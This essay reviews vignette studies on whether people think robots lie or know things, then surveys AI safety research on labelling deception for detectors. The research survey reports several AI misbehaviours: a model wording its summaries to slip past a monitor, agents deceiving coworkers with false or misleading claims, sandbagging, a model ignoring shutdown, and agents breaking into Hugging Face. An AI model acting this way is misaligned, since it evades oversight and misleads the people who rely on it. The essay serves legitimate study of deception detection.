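Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel, who is either an experienced employee or an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks that she is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he replies that she is not in the hotel. For some participants this was false. Others learned that she had just gone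 out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true by accident.

The table gives the share of participants who said yes to each question. The figures in the last two rows follow from Kneer's published regressions.

| Question | Employee, false statement | Robot, false statement | Employee, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
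| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

The story separates three conditions that philosophers have proposed for lying: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Most participants said that Ken lied even when his statement was true and few thought he had deceived anyone. Whether Ken was a man or a robot, they did not think a lie had to be false or had to deceive the listener.

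Kneer concluded that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. The evidence for this is good when the statement is false. Both figures were 92%, although with about 95 people judging each version, the true figures could differ by up to eight points either way. The evidence is weaker when the statement is true, because 97% said that the employee intended to deceive and only 78% said this of the robot. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Kneer reports this difference but still writes in summary that people ascribe the intention equally to both. Perhaps a false statement was enough for most readers to ascribe the intention, and some considered what a robot can intend only when the statement was true.

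Participants also gave the robot about as much blame as the employee, on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. These similar averages do not prove that people blame the two equally, because each participant judged only one of them, and someone who reads only about a robot may rate it by the standards she has for robots.

These answers are now mainly of historical interest, because Kneer collected them before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. Few of his participants would have talked at length with a machine that answered fluently, and they were judging an imaginary one. He called for replications with other stories and methods.

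### A robot that pollutes the groundwater

In the same year, Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked whether people ascribe to machines the states of mind that make a person culpable, such as recklessness, which means knowingly running the risk of causing harm. They recruited 614 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 513. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Three details varied:

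- Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company, or a robot that can make its own decisions.
- Jarvis knows about the pollution or does not.
- The season is dry and many people fall seriously ill, or it is rainy and nobody does.

About 43 people read each of the twelve versions. They rated how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and wanted it.

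Readers' judgments depended most on whether Jarvis knew what would happen. They thought the action about equally wrong whichever of the three agents did it. They also gave the three similar ratings for wanting to pollute the water, and these stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when Jarvis knew. So readers generally did not think that either the robot or the employee wanted to cause harm.

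Blame followed a different pattern. When people fell ill, readers blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. They also blamed it less than when nobody fell ill, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. They suggest that once people have been hurt, readers want to hold a human responsible. There is strong evidence that the outcome affected blame differently for the robot than for the employee or the company, but much weaker evidence that harm reduced the robot's blame. That reduction was barely significant when the robot knew about the pollution and not significant when it did not.

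Both stories describe some of the mental states that participants are asked about. In one, the robot Ken "thinks" that the manager is in her office, and in half the versions of the other, Jarvis "knows" about the pollution. When readers of those versions agree that Jarvis knew, this mostly shows that they read the story, and Stuart and Kneer use the question partly to check that they did. The ratings of desire are more informative, since the story doesn't mention what Jarvis wants.

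### Machines, tools or companions

More recent experiments concern systems that people actually use. In November 2024, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, randomly assigned 470 American adults without special knowledge of computing to four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched nothing. All then rated on a seven-point scale how far language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions and feeling tired.

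The average rating was 2.76 after the companion video and 2.40 in the other groups. Judging by the published margins of error, this difference is about 0.4 standard deviations, similar in size to the framing effects found in moral judgment. The difference was about half a point for cognitive capacities (5.00 versus 4.47) and for those that Chen and colleagues call emotional (2.15 versus 1.62), but ratings of bodily capacities did not change. Ratings after the machine and tool videos were about the same as without a video, perhaps because most people already thought of language models as machines or tools.

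Participants may have been repeating what the video said or giving the answer they thought the experimenters wanted. Chen and colleagues partly addressed the first possibility by leaving out the five capacities mentioned in the companion video, and the effect remained. The second is harder to rule out, because anyone who has just watched a video about artificial companions can guess its purpose.

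In August 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment, with 604 new participants, to test whether people would treat the system differently as well as rate it differently. Participants answered eight difficult factual questions, each shown with an answer from a fictitious language model called Theta. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves. One said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and then that diving there is completely banned. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, with the four groups ranging from 74% to 77%. The companion video again raised the ratings of mental capacities, but it did not make people rely on Theta more.

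The machine video had the opposite result. It made people more careful but did not change what they thought about the mental capacities of language models. They accepted 57% of Theta's self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants. So what people say about an AI system's mind and how far they trust it can change separately, at least when they answer quiz questions with nothing at stake. Someone who confides in a chatbot every evening may behave differently.

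Participants in both experiments rated ten of the same capacities, so the results can be compared over time. Ratings of the five cognitive ones, which included reasoning and knowing things, fell from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, even though developers had improved their models. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have become more familiar with the technology. But the second experiment used different people, selected them with slightly different questions, and had them rate fewer capacities, which may explain some of the drop.

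### A belief about the machine or a way of speaking

Suppose a participant answers yes when asked whether the robot Ken intended to deceive the guest. She may believe that the robot has intentions just as people do. She may be using "intended" only as shorthand for the fact that its program was set to keep guests away from the manager. She may be going along with the story, as someone can agree that the fox in a fable flattered the crow without holding any view about real foxes. Or she may have no opinion about whether robots have minds and find the word useful for predicting what this one will do.

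Researchers who study how people deal with robots often say that we can attribute a mental state to a machine without taking a position on whether the state is real. We can certainly talk this way, but it is less clear that we can think this way, because anyone who thinks a robot intends to deceive already thinks it has an intention. However, people can accept an assumption for some purpose without believing it, as a mathematician does when she assumes the opposite of what she wants to prove. On a questionnaire, someone who believes the assumption and someone who only finds it useful will tick the same box.

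Stuart and Kneer tested whether people mean "knew" literally when they say it of a robot. After the main questions, they showed participants the story again with four statements together: that Jarvis knew about the pollution, that Jarvis "knew" about it (in quotation marks), that Jarvis had information about it, and that Jarvis was aware of it. If people used "knew" only loosely for the robot, they should have preferred the more cautious statements for the robot but not for the employee. They did not, and Stuart and Kneer concluded that people ascribe knowledge to robots in the full sense.

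The test is ingenious but does not establish this much. Participants rated each statement separately and could agree with all four, so nobody had to choose between a literal and a looser description. Half the versions also stated outright that Jarvis knows about the pollution, so rejecting "knew" meant contradicting the text. A better test would describe only what the robot does, not its state of mind, and make participants pick the statement that fits best. Experimenters could also ask participants what else follows from their answers, for example whether the robot would try another excuse if the guest saw the manager. People who mean "intended" literally should expect a second excuse more often than people who are only following the story.

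Other findings suggest that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. Stuart and Kneer cite a study by Banks in which people credited robots and humans with mental states equally when the two behaved alike, yet roughly 60% said no when she asked directly whether a robot had a mind. Kneer also reports that people who accepted a painting by an AI system as art would not say that the system had wanted to make a painting. In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants' ratings averaged 2.2 out of 7 for a group of five capacities that included having intentions and holding beliefs, and 5.2 for the group that included knowing things. On the definition that Gettier attacked, nobody can know something without believing it. If the averages reflect the individual items, these participants seem to have used "know" in a weaker sense that doesn't require belief, as when people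 say that an encyclopaedia knows a lot.

Blame may also presuppose less than it seems to. *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency* (Noh, 2025), a meta-analysis of earlier psychological experiments, found that people treat some real AI systems as moral agents even when they do not think the systems are conscious or have free will. People also spread responsibility among users, programmers and manufacturers, even when they do not think these people did anything wrong. A person who blames a robot for polluted water may therefore partly mean that somebody has to answer for the damage. The meta-analysis appeared in early 2025, so most of its experiments must concern older systems.

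None of the four readings fits all these results. Many people seem to mean it when they say that a machine knows something, though perhaps in an undemanding sense. The case for reading "intends" literally is weaker, because people readily agree that an AI in a story intends something but mostly deny that language models in general have intentions.

### What the answers are evidence for

Vignette studies are a good way to find out how people will use a word and what prompts them to use it. A company that responds to a complaint by explaining that software cannot lie should expect many customers to disagree, whatever philosophers think about intentions. In *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents*, Tok, Powell and Guellaï (2026) examined 36 studies and found that human-like behaviour and cultural context, among other factors, encourage people to see machines as moral agents.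 They note that few researchers have measured this perception directly and most have relied on indirect signs such as blame. Noh's finding about blame is a reason to be careful with such signs.

The question "Is the robot's behavior deceptive?" raises a similar problem. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a 2024 study, reports how 498 people answered it after each had read one of three stories. The robot in the story said something false about the world, concealed a capacity it had, or appeared to have a capacity it lacked. Participants found concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. But people can call a robot's behaviour deceptive and blame the manufacturer, just as they can call packaging deceptive without ascribing any intention to the box. Experimenters who want to know whether people ascribe an intention to the robot have to ask that separately.

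Kneer's studies and those of Chen and colleagues used only participants in the United States, so their percentages may not hold in other cultures. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spatola and colleagues in which people judged how plausible it was to interpret scenes of humans with robots in terms of thoughts, emotions or spirits. Among East Asian participants, those with stronger animistic beliefs, such as the belief that objects can have a soul, were more willing to attribute thought to the robots but no more willing to attribute emotion. Western participants with stronger animistic beliefs were more willing to attribute emotion but no more willing to attribute thought.

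The answers are poor evidence about whether an AI system really has intentions. Chen and colleagues changed people's ratings with a short video that did not change the language models, so the difference between the groups cannot reflect anything about the models. Freire and colleagues make a similar point about ELIZA, a simple early chatbot to which users ascribed understanding and empathy because of superficial cues. They add that this does not make every such attribution mistaken. People who would see a mind in almost anything that talks will also see one in a machine that has one, so their impression doesn't help to tell whether a machine has a mind.

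Participants in Kneer's experiment judged that a robot lies if it says the opposite of what it thinks in order to mislead someone. Their answers support the view that the ordinary concept of lying is not limited to human beings, which counts against the claim that machines cannot lie by definition. But Kneer wrote what the robot, Ken, thinks into the story. With an actual AI system, researchers have to study the system to find out whether it represents its statement as false and whether it makes the statement in order to mislead.

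## Labelling AI behaviour as deceptive in safety research

Researchers who study a real AI system cannot stipulate what it believes, as Kneer did with his robot receptionist. Some hope to build a deception detector, which would flag deception even when the system's output looks innocent. The usual design is a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes as it processes text and learns to tell from them whether the model is being deceptive or honest.

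The probe learns from transcripts that someone has already labelled deceptive or honest. Testing it also requires labelled transcripts, because we can count its mistakes only if we know the right answers. Each label is a judgment about a case. If the labellers make the same mistake throughout, the probe learns that mistake and the test counts it as correct.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the main obstacle to progress is a lack of examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome. They set aside flattery and similar faults, which developers can measure in a model's output and reduce by further training, whereas a system that deceives strategically might behave well whenever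 it suspects a test.

### Reflex, role-play and changed beliefs

A stick insect misleads predators by the shape of its body and cannot stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, is more flexible, but it may only have learned that whining opens the door. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to believe she has a good hand, and she would play differently if she thought he had seen her cards. Smith and colleagues count only behaviour like the poker player's as strategic. To classify the dog, an experimenter has to vary what the owner believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is obviously not fooled, it is probably following a habit.

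The same doubt arises about AI systems. Farquhar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the decisions. Their artificial data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned to hide its bias, or training may have made critical wording its automatic response to some nationalities. Smith and colleagues expect that it was automatic, because the training task was so narrow, but they think only further investigation could settle the question. If a test set labels both plans and automatic responses as deceptive, a detector that caught every plan but no automatic responses might score poorly, while one that caught only automatic responses might score well.

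Role-play can also make it unclear whether a false answer is deceptive. Developers train their models to act as honest assistants, so researchers who want examples of deception often put a model in a story that encourages it. In one prompt from MASK, an honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents. The prompt implies that there has been a security breach, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, while narrating its rigid posture and steady voice. MASK labels this answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to fool anyone, since an actor who says something false on stage is not deceiving the audience.

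To check, they asked several models whether they were likely to see such prompts in real use. The larger and newer models found most MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts written by real users. Because this question might itself make a model suspicious, they also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to guess each prompt writer's job. It often guessed AI safety researcher for the MASK prompts, but rarely for the real ones. This is good evidence that the model can recognise the stories as artificial, though it may not do so while playing its role in them.

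Another example comes from an early version of a dataset by Kretschmar and colleagues, who have since revised it. A user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter reply. The model Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately obstructing the user. The wrong letter alone looks like a lie told to prevent harm, but the explanation defeats the purpose of a lie. The model may have been combining a refusal with the instruction to reply with a letter.

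Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a model's belief in one conversation and count any contrary statement in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini then said it was Qwen and usually kept saying so under questioning. It was less persistent when told to *pretend* to be Qwen, and models in the MASK stories almost always identified themselves correctly when told they could stop role-playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was false but sincere. But a determined liar would also stay in character, and they admit that questioning is least reliable when a model is keeping up a lie.

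The three problems have a common source. We can often work out an agent's beliefs, desires or actions from the other two. We know that a hungry dog wants food, so we can infer where it thinks the food is from where it looks. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its desires, and in a pure conversation its only actions are more statements.

### Five workarounds

Smith and colleagues examine five ways round these problems and find all of them useful but insufficient.

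One approach is to look for known falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but the researcher still has to know what the model believes and decide whether a line in a role-play counts as a false statement.

The approach may also miss deception that uses only true statements. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi 2026) found this to be common in a simulated company where AI agents divide up work for their employees. Alice and Carol have each said in private messages that they refuse to work with Bob because of repeated harassment, but one of them has to. The agents' instructions forbid them to reveal private information, and other agents keep asking for reasons. An agent can therefore be honest, keep the secret or get its employee the task she wants, but not all three. Nobody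 told the agents to deceive. Of 140 agents running on open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained model, 135 tried to keep their employee away from Bob. Of these, 41 made false claims and another 66 misled the others using only true statements, for example by presenting a wish to learn something new as the real reason. A detector of falsehoods would have nothing to find in those 66 cases unless someone asked the agents directly whether they had given their real reasons.

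Another workaround is to take labels from the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model is easy to label if it writes that it will mislead the user. However, this method labels deception as honest whenever the model doesn't state it in its reasoning, so a detector could score well just by recognising the words models use to announce a deception. Future models may also need to write down less of their reasoning, or may learn to disguise it. Written reasoning can also be hard to interpret. Taraz and colleagues found that 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Of these, 18 then argued the doubt away, and 12 of the 18 ended up treating the claim as true.

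Researchers can also try to implant a known belief by training a model further on invented documents that present it as fact. They then have to check whether the model has acquired the belief, which is as hard as finding out what any other model believes. The check is even harder if they also train the model to hide the belief.

Studying deception in realistic work avoids some of the artificiality of contrived tests. When an agent edits files or uses tools, its actions can contradict what it says. But its behaviour also has more possible explanations, many of them harmless, and present systems may not deceive strategically in such settings at all.

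The last option is to train a detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues object that, without confidently labelled strategic cases, nobody could confirm that it had worked, and a developer would want that confirmation before halting a product because of the detector's alarm. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

### The comparison with ape language

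In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute make a broader complaint about research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people do not want. They compare it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird", which convinced many people that she was combining words to say something new. The psychologist Herbert Terrace had similar hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim, until he recorded every exchange and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim's signs without noticing. One famous 16-sign "sentence" of Nim's only repeated a demand for an orange. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was also responding to unintended cues from his trainer.

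Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming repeats four mistakes of the ape researchers.

- **Anecdotes.** People often retell how GPT-4 posed as a blind person to persuade a worker hired online to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. They seldom add that the researcher suggested the hiring website and operated it for the model.
- **Missing controls.** In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers told models to answer dangerous questions wrongly, and the models did. The result is what we would expect if models simply follow instructions.
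- **Weak theory.** Nobody has specified what would count as evidence of scheming. Researchers may give a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story and report its choice as scheming, though the conflict alone might explain the choice.
- **Exaggerated language.** One study reported "spontaneous deception" when a model did not tell auditors about a request to write favourable comments about its company. The model may not have considered the request unethical.

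Summerfield and colleagues' best suggestion is to change the cover story. Suppose a model is told to finish some sums no matter what and also to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on with the sums. An experimenter could give it an equally contradictory pair of instructions about which dessert to recommend. If its responses are just as inconsistent, the shutdown result is evidence of how it handles contradictory instructions, not of a wish to survive. Experimental philosophers likewise change one feature of a vignette at a time. But a model that ignores a shutdown command would still be dangerous, whatever the explanation. Summerfield and colleagues agree that a capacity for harm creates a risk, though they consider the risk smaller if the model would never use that capacity without instructions.

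They reviewed work up to the middle of 2025. Taraz and colleagues meet several of the reviewers' demands by counting the behaviour over many runs and giving no instruction to deceive. In a further experiment, Alice's agent could accept another appointment at the only time Bob could meet. Several models then cited the appointment as if it could not be moved. In a control condition, in which Alice had no objection to Bob, her agent usually offered to move it, so the excuse depended on the motive. The experiments still cover a single scenario, and some of the models wrote that they might be taking part in a test.

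### Whether prediction justifies the vocabulary

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in a position paper, *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. As Taraz and colleagues summarise the objection in both papers, researchers observe a behaviour, name it with a word from everyday psychology, and then treat the name as if it established the corresponding state of mind. For deception detectors, this reasoning would be circular. If labellers call transcripts deceptive because of how the model behaved, a probe trained on those labels can at most show that the model's internal activations differ when it behaves that way. A positive result from the probe is then not independent evidence that the model intended to deceive.

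Taraz and colleagues reply that words such as "goal" are justified because they help predict behaviour. Someone who infers what an agent is trying to achieve from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than someone who does not. The researchers say that this usually held in their experiments, and they make no claim about whether the agent has the mental states that these words would denote in a human. Smith and colleagues hold a similar view, based on Dennett's intentional stance.

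The reply answers the charge that the vocabulary is useless, but it doesn't justify every word equally. "Alice's agent wants to keep her away from Bob" predicts which task the agent will claim, which proposals it will refuse and when it will need an excuse. "The agent knows that its claim is false" needs separate justification. It has to predict something that would not happen if the agent believed the claim. In one run, an agent noticed that a claim it had just posted was false, left it there because it was useful, and admitted this only to Alice. This is the right kind of evidence, because the agent told one thing to the people it was trying to persuade and another to the person it worked for. One run is only an anecdote, but an experimenter could ask every agent for a private report and count how often the reports contradict the public claims.

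### A formal definition and its test cases

Labellers would disagree less if they had an agreed definition. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, set out the standard philosophical account. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to form a false belief, and to lie is to assert something that one does not believe. A footballer who feints deceives an opponent without asserting anything, and so without lying. People can also say false things without lying, as in jokes, fiction and honest mistakes, and can mislead someone by accident without deceiving them.

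*Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues, 2023) formally defines intentional deception and checks the definition against examples. Summerfield and colleagues, who criticise much of the field, single this work out for its careful definition. A formal definition makes explicit which conditions matter, so anyone can look for a case that meets them without being deception. But to apply a definition that requires intention, a labeller must still find out what the model intends, so the definition alone does not remove the difficulties that Smith and colleagues describe.

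One could define deception without requiring intent. Taraz and colleagues use a behavioural definition, on which an agent deceives if it systematically attempts to make another agent believe something false, whatever it intends. Williams and colleagues point out that this definition is in tension with the hope of finding deception inside a model, because that is possible only if internal states distinguish deceiving from merely misleading.

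Under the behavioural definition, the 12 agents that came to treat their own false claims as true deceived their colleagues. That label is useful to an employer who wants to know whether she can rely on what such agents say. Summerfield and colleagues also require a deceiver to privately keep an accurate picture of the truth, which makes these agents doubtful cases, as humans would be in the same position. A single label of "deceptive" hides this difference, so a dataset would be more useful if it recorded separately whether the statement was false, whether the model had represented it as false and whether misleading the listener served a goal.

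### Measures compared with human ratings

Another way to settle what counts as deception is to propose several measures and see which best matches people's judgments. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) does this for conversations between language models, including a task in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to view a house. Twenty people rated 60 conversations for deceptiveness on a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each measure's correlation with these ratings, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly together.

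| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| How far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth | 0.788 |
| How far the listener's beliefs moved in any direction | 0.738 |
| Share of statements that a language model calls deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of statements that a language model calls false | 0.609 |
| Average deceptiveness that a language model assigns, from 1 to 5 | 0.584 |

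Abdulhai and colleagues proposed the measure that did best, which they call belief misalignment. It compares the listener's beliefs with the facts before and after the conversation and divides the change by the number of statements the speaker made. The result comes from only 60 conversations and is compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about 0.67 and 0.87, so the measure's lead over the next one is uncertain.

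The measure can also give odd results. Suppose a house has a garden but no garage, and the buyer thinks each is 50% likely. The seller says that there is a garage, and the buyer's confidence in a garage rises to 90%, which is 40 points further from the truth. The seller then truthfully says that there is a garden, and the buyer's confidence in a garden also rises to 90%, which is 40 points closer to the truth. The changes cancel out, so the seller scores zero despite lying about the garage. A seller who misremembered the house would also score the same as one who lied about it.

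Agreement with human ratings is good evidence that a measure follows the ordinary use of "deceptive". But the experiments on robots suggested that people sometimes apply the word without ascribing an intention. A measure could therefore match ordinary ratings closely and still fail to distinguish the liar from the forgetful seller, which it needs to do to detect strategic deception.

### A causal account

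Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, asks what causes the misleading output. He imagines a system that tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of the time, it says it will trade and will not admit it. Nothing in the system selects the concealment because of its effect on anyone, even though the transcript looks like a plan to deceive.

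He lists four mistakes researchers can make when inferring deceit from such transcripts, and he tested each on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

1. **Treating a later report as evidence of an earlier decision.** He told the models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". When asked later, they gave answers spread across all ten. Every run had been identical until that question, so no particular choice could have existed beforehand. When the instructions told the models that their secret choice was number 8, they gave about 99.9% of the probability to 8.
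2. **Treating an output as a preference.** A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and software usually draws one at random. Where the less likely answer remained available for drawing, about one answer in five was false, even when the model favoured the true one.
3. **Treating a preference for a false answer as a preference for misleading someone.** A model may favour a false answer because it has made a mistake.
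4. **Treating a deceptive strategy as the model's own invention.** The prompt or the training data may have supplied it.

To test for the third mistake, he had each model play a trading agent that has received an insider tip, and varied whether its manager, Amy, already knew about the tip. Both models were more inclined to deny the tip if Amy was unaware of it, Gemma by 33 percentage points and Qwen by 13. This sensitivity to what the listener knows is what separates the poker player from the dog. But the effect depended heavily on how the question was framed. With positively framed questions it was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively framed ones it was 8 points and 1 point.

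The test also shows why single transcripts are hard to label. A model might deny the tip in 60% of runs when the manager does not know and in 20% when she does. If her knowing never causes a denial, about two thirds of the denials in the first condition happened because she could be misled. The other third would have happened anyway, and a transcript may not show which kind it is. A researcher could give each denial in the first condition a probability of about 67% of being deceptive, instead of labelling it deceptive, and test the detector by checking whether it flags more transcripts when the manager does not know.

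Shkolnikov concludes that, as far as he knows, no existing experiment establishes from deceptive behaviour that a model has agency, meaning that an objective of its own drives what it does. In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test broke into the company Hugging Face. He considers even this strong evidence only of dangerous capability, not of malicious or deceptive agency, because the test had supplied the goal and the surrounding software had kept the models working towards it.

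His conclusion is correct about the experiments he discusses, but it may be impossible to design one that would satisfy him. He argues that training and input already account for a model's output, so no objective of its own is needed to explain it. That would be true of any trained model, however cunning. A detector does not need to meet his standard either, because he defines deceit as misrepresenting what one knows with the intent to mislead and to achieve an objective, and he allows that someone else may have supplied the objective. A person who lies on her employer's orders, for example, is still lying. Where the goal came from matters more for deciding whether to change the prompt, the training or the software around the model than for deciding whether the model deceived.

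### How far raters agree

Whichever definition a project adopts, at least two people should independently label some of the same transcripts. Suppose two raters each call 30 of 100 transcripts deceptive, and 20 of these are the same. Each rater then calls 10 transcripts deceptive that the other calls honest, and both call the remaining 60 honest. They agree on 20 + 60 = 80 transcripts, or 80%.

Some of this agreement would occur even if they assigned their labels at random. The chance that both would call a given transcript deceptive is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and the chance that both would call it honest is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, which makes 0.58 together. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters have filled:

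κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement we would expect by chance. The same 80% raw agreement can give very different kappas, depending on how much agreement we would expect by chance.

| Transcripts each rater calls deceptive | Shared | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 20 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
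| 10 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

In the last row, the raters agree on 80% of the transcripts without agreeing on a single example of deception. Strategic deception is probably rare in ordinary use, so a dataset of everyday transcripts could easily resemble that row.

Disagreement between raters also limits what a test of a detector can show. Suppose a detector perfectly reproduces one rater's labels in the example with a kappa of 0.52. Scored by the other rater's labels, it finds only 20 of 30 deceptive transcripts, and 10 of its 30 alarms are false. We cannot tell whether the detector is excellent or mediocre until the raters settle the 20 transcripts they disagree on. If most of these turn out to be role-play, the raters probably mean different things by "deceptive", and reading more carefully will not resolve their disagreement. Even perfect agreement would not prove the labels right, because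 both raters might mistake the same story for a lie.

Abdulhai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.788, which does not measure agreement between raters. If one rater always scored transcripts two points lower than another, their ratings would correlate perfectly even though they never gave the same score.

### Language models as judges

Reading thousands of transcripts takes people a long time, so researchers increasingly use language models to label them. Taraz and colleagues gave their judge, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, written rules for what counts as a false claim and what counts as misdirection. The judge first labelled each agent from what the agent had read and done, without seeing its reasoning. It then read the reasoning of the agents it had flagged and decided whether they had acknowledged that their claim was false or that their stated reason was not the real one. The researchers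 ran the procedure three times for each agent and took the majority label. The three runs all gave different labels in only one case, which a person decided. People also reviewed every label of false claim or misdirection.

Running the judge three times shows how consistent it is under the same instructions, but cannot reveal an error that the instructions cause each time, and the rules affect the results a good deal. An agent flagged for misdirection keeps the label only if its reasoning contains an acknowledgment, and otherwise counts as not deceptive. Taraz and colleagues had to skip this step for models whose developers do not let outsiders see the reasoning. The same conduct could therefore be labelled "misdirection" when the reasoning is hidden and "no deception" when it is visible. Taraz and colleagues warn that the two sets of counts are not directly comparable.

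Results from Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the form of the question matters too. In conversations where a model gave nutrition advice, the judge called only about 12% of the adviser's statements deceptive when asked yes or no. When it rated each statement's deceptiveness from 1 to 5, the average, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.44, not far below the midpoint. The choice of measure can even reverse a comparison. Of the four tasks, bargaining over a set of items was the most deceptive by the share of statements the judge called deceptive, and the least deceptive by belief misalignment. That reversal is due more to a difference between definitions than to wording, but someone who read only that one task was "more deceptive" than another could not tell which definition was used.

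Shkolnikov found the effect of question framing in models reporting on their own conduct, so its size may not carry over to judges. It is still a good reason to ask a judge each question in two forms, for example "Was the agent honest?" and "Did the agent mislead anyone?", and to calculate kappa between the two sets of labels. As with framing effects on people, if two wordings mean exactly the same thing but lead to conflicting labels for a transcript, one of the labels is wrong.

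Researchers can check a judge's accuracy only on cases whose answers they know independently. Shkolnikov produced some by placing a record in the prompt, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asking whether there were more than five. These cases test whether a judge can recognise a false answer when it can see the record. Testing whether it can also recognise an attempt to mislead would require cases in which the model's answers changed when researchers varied what the listener knew.
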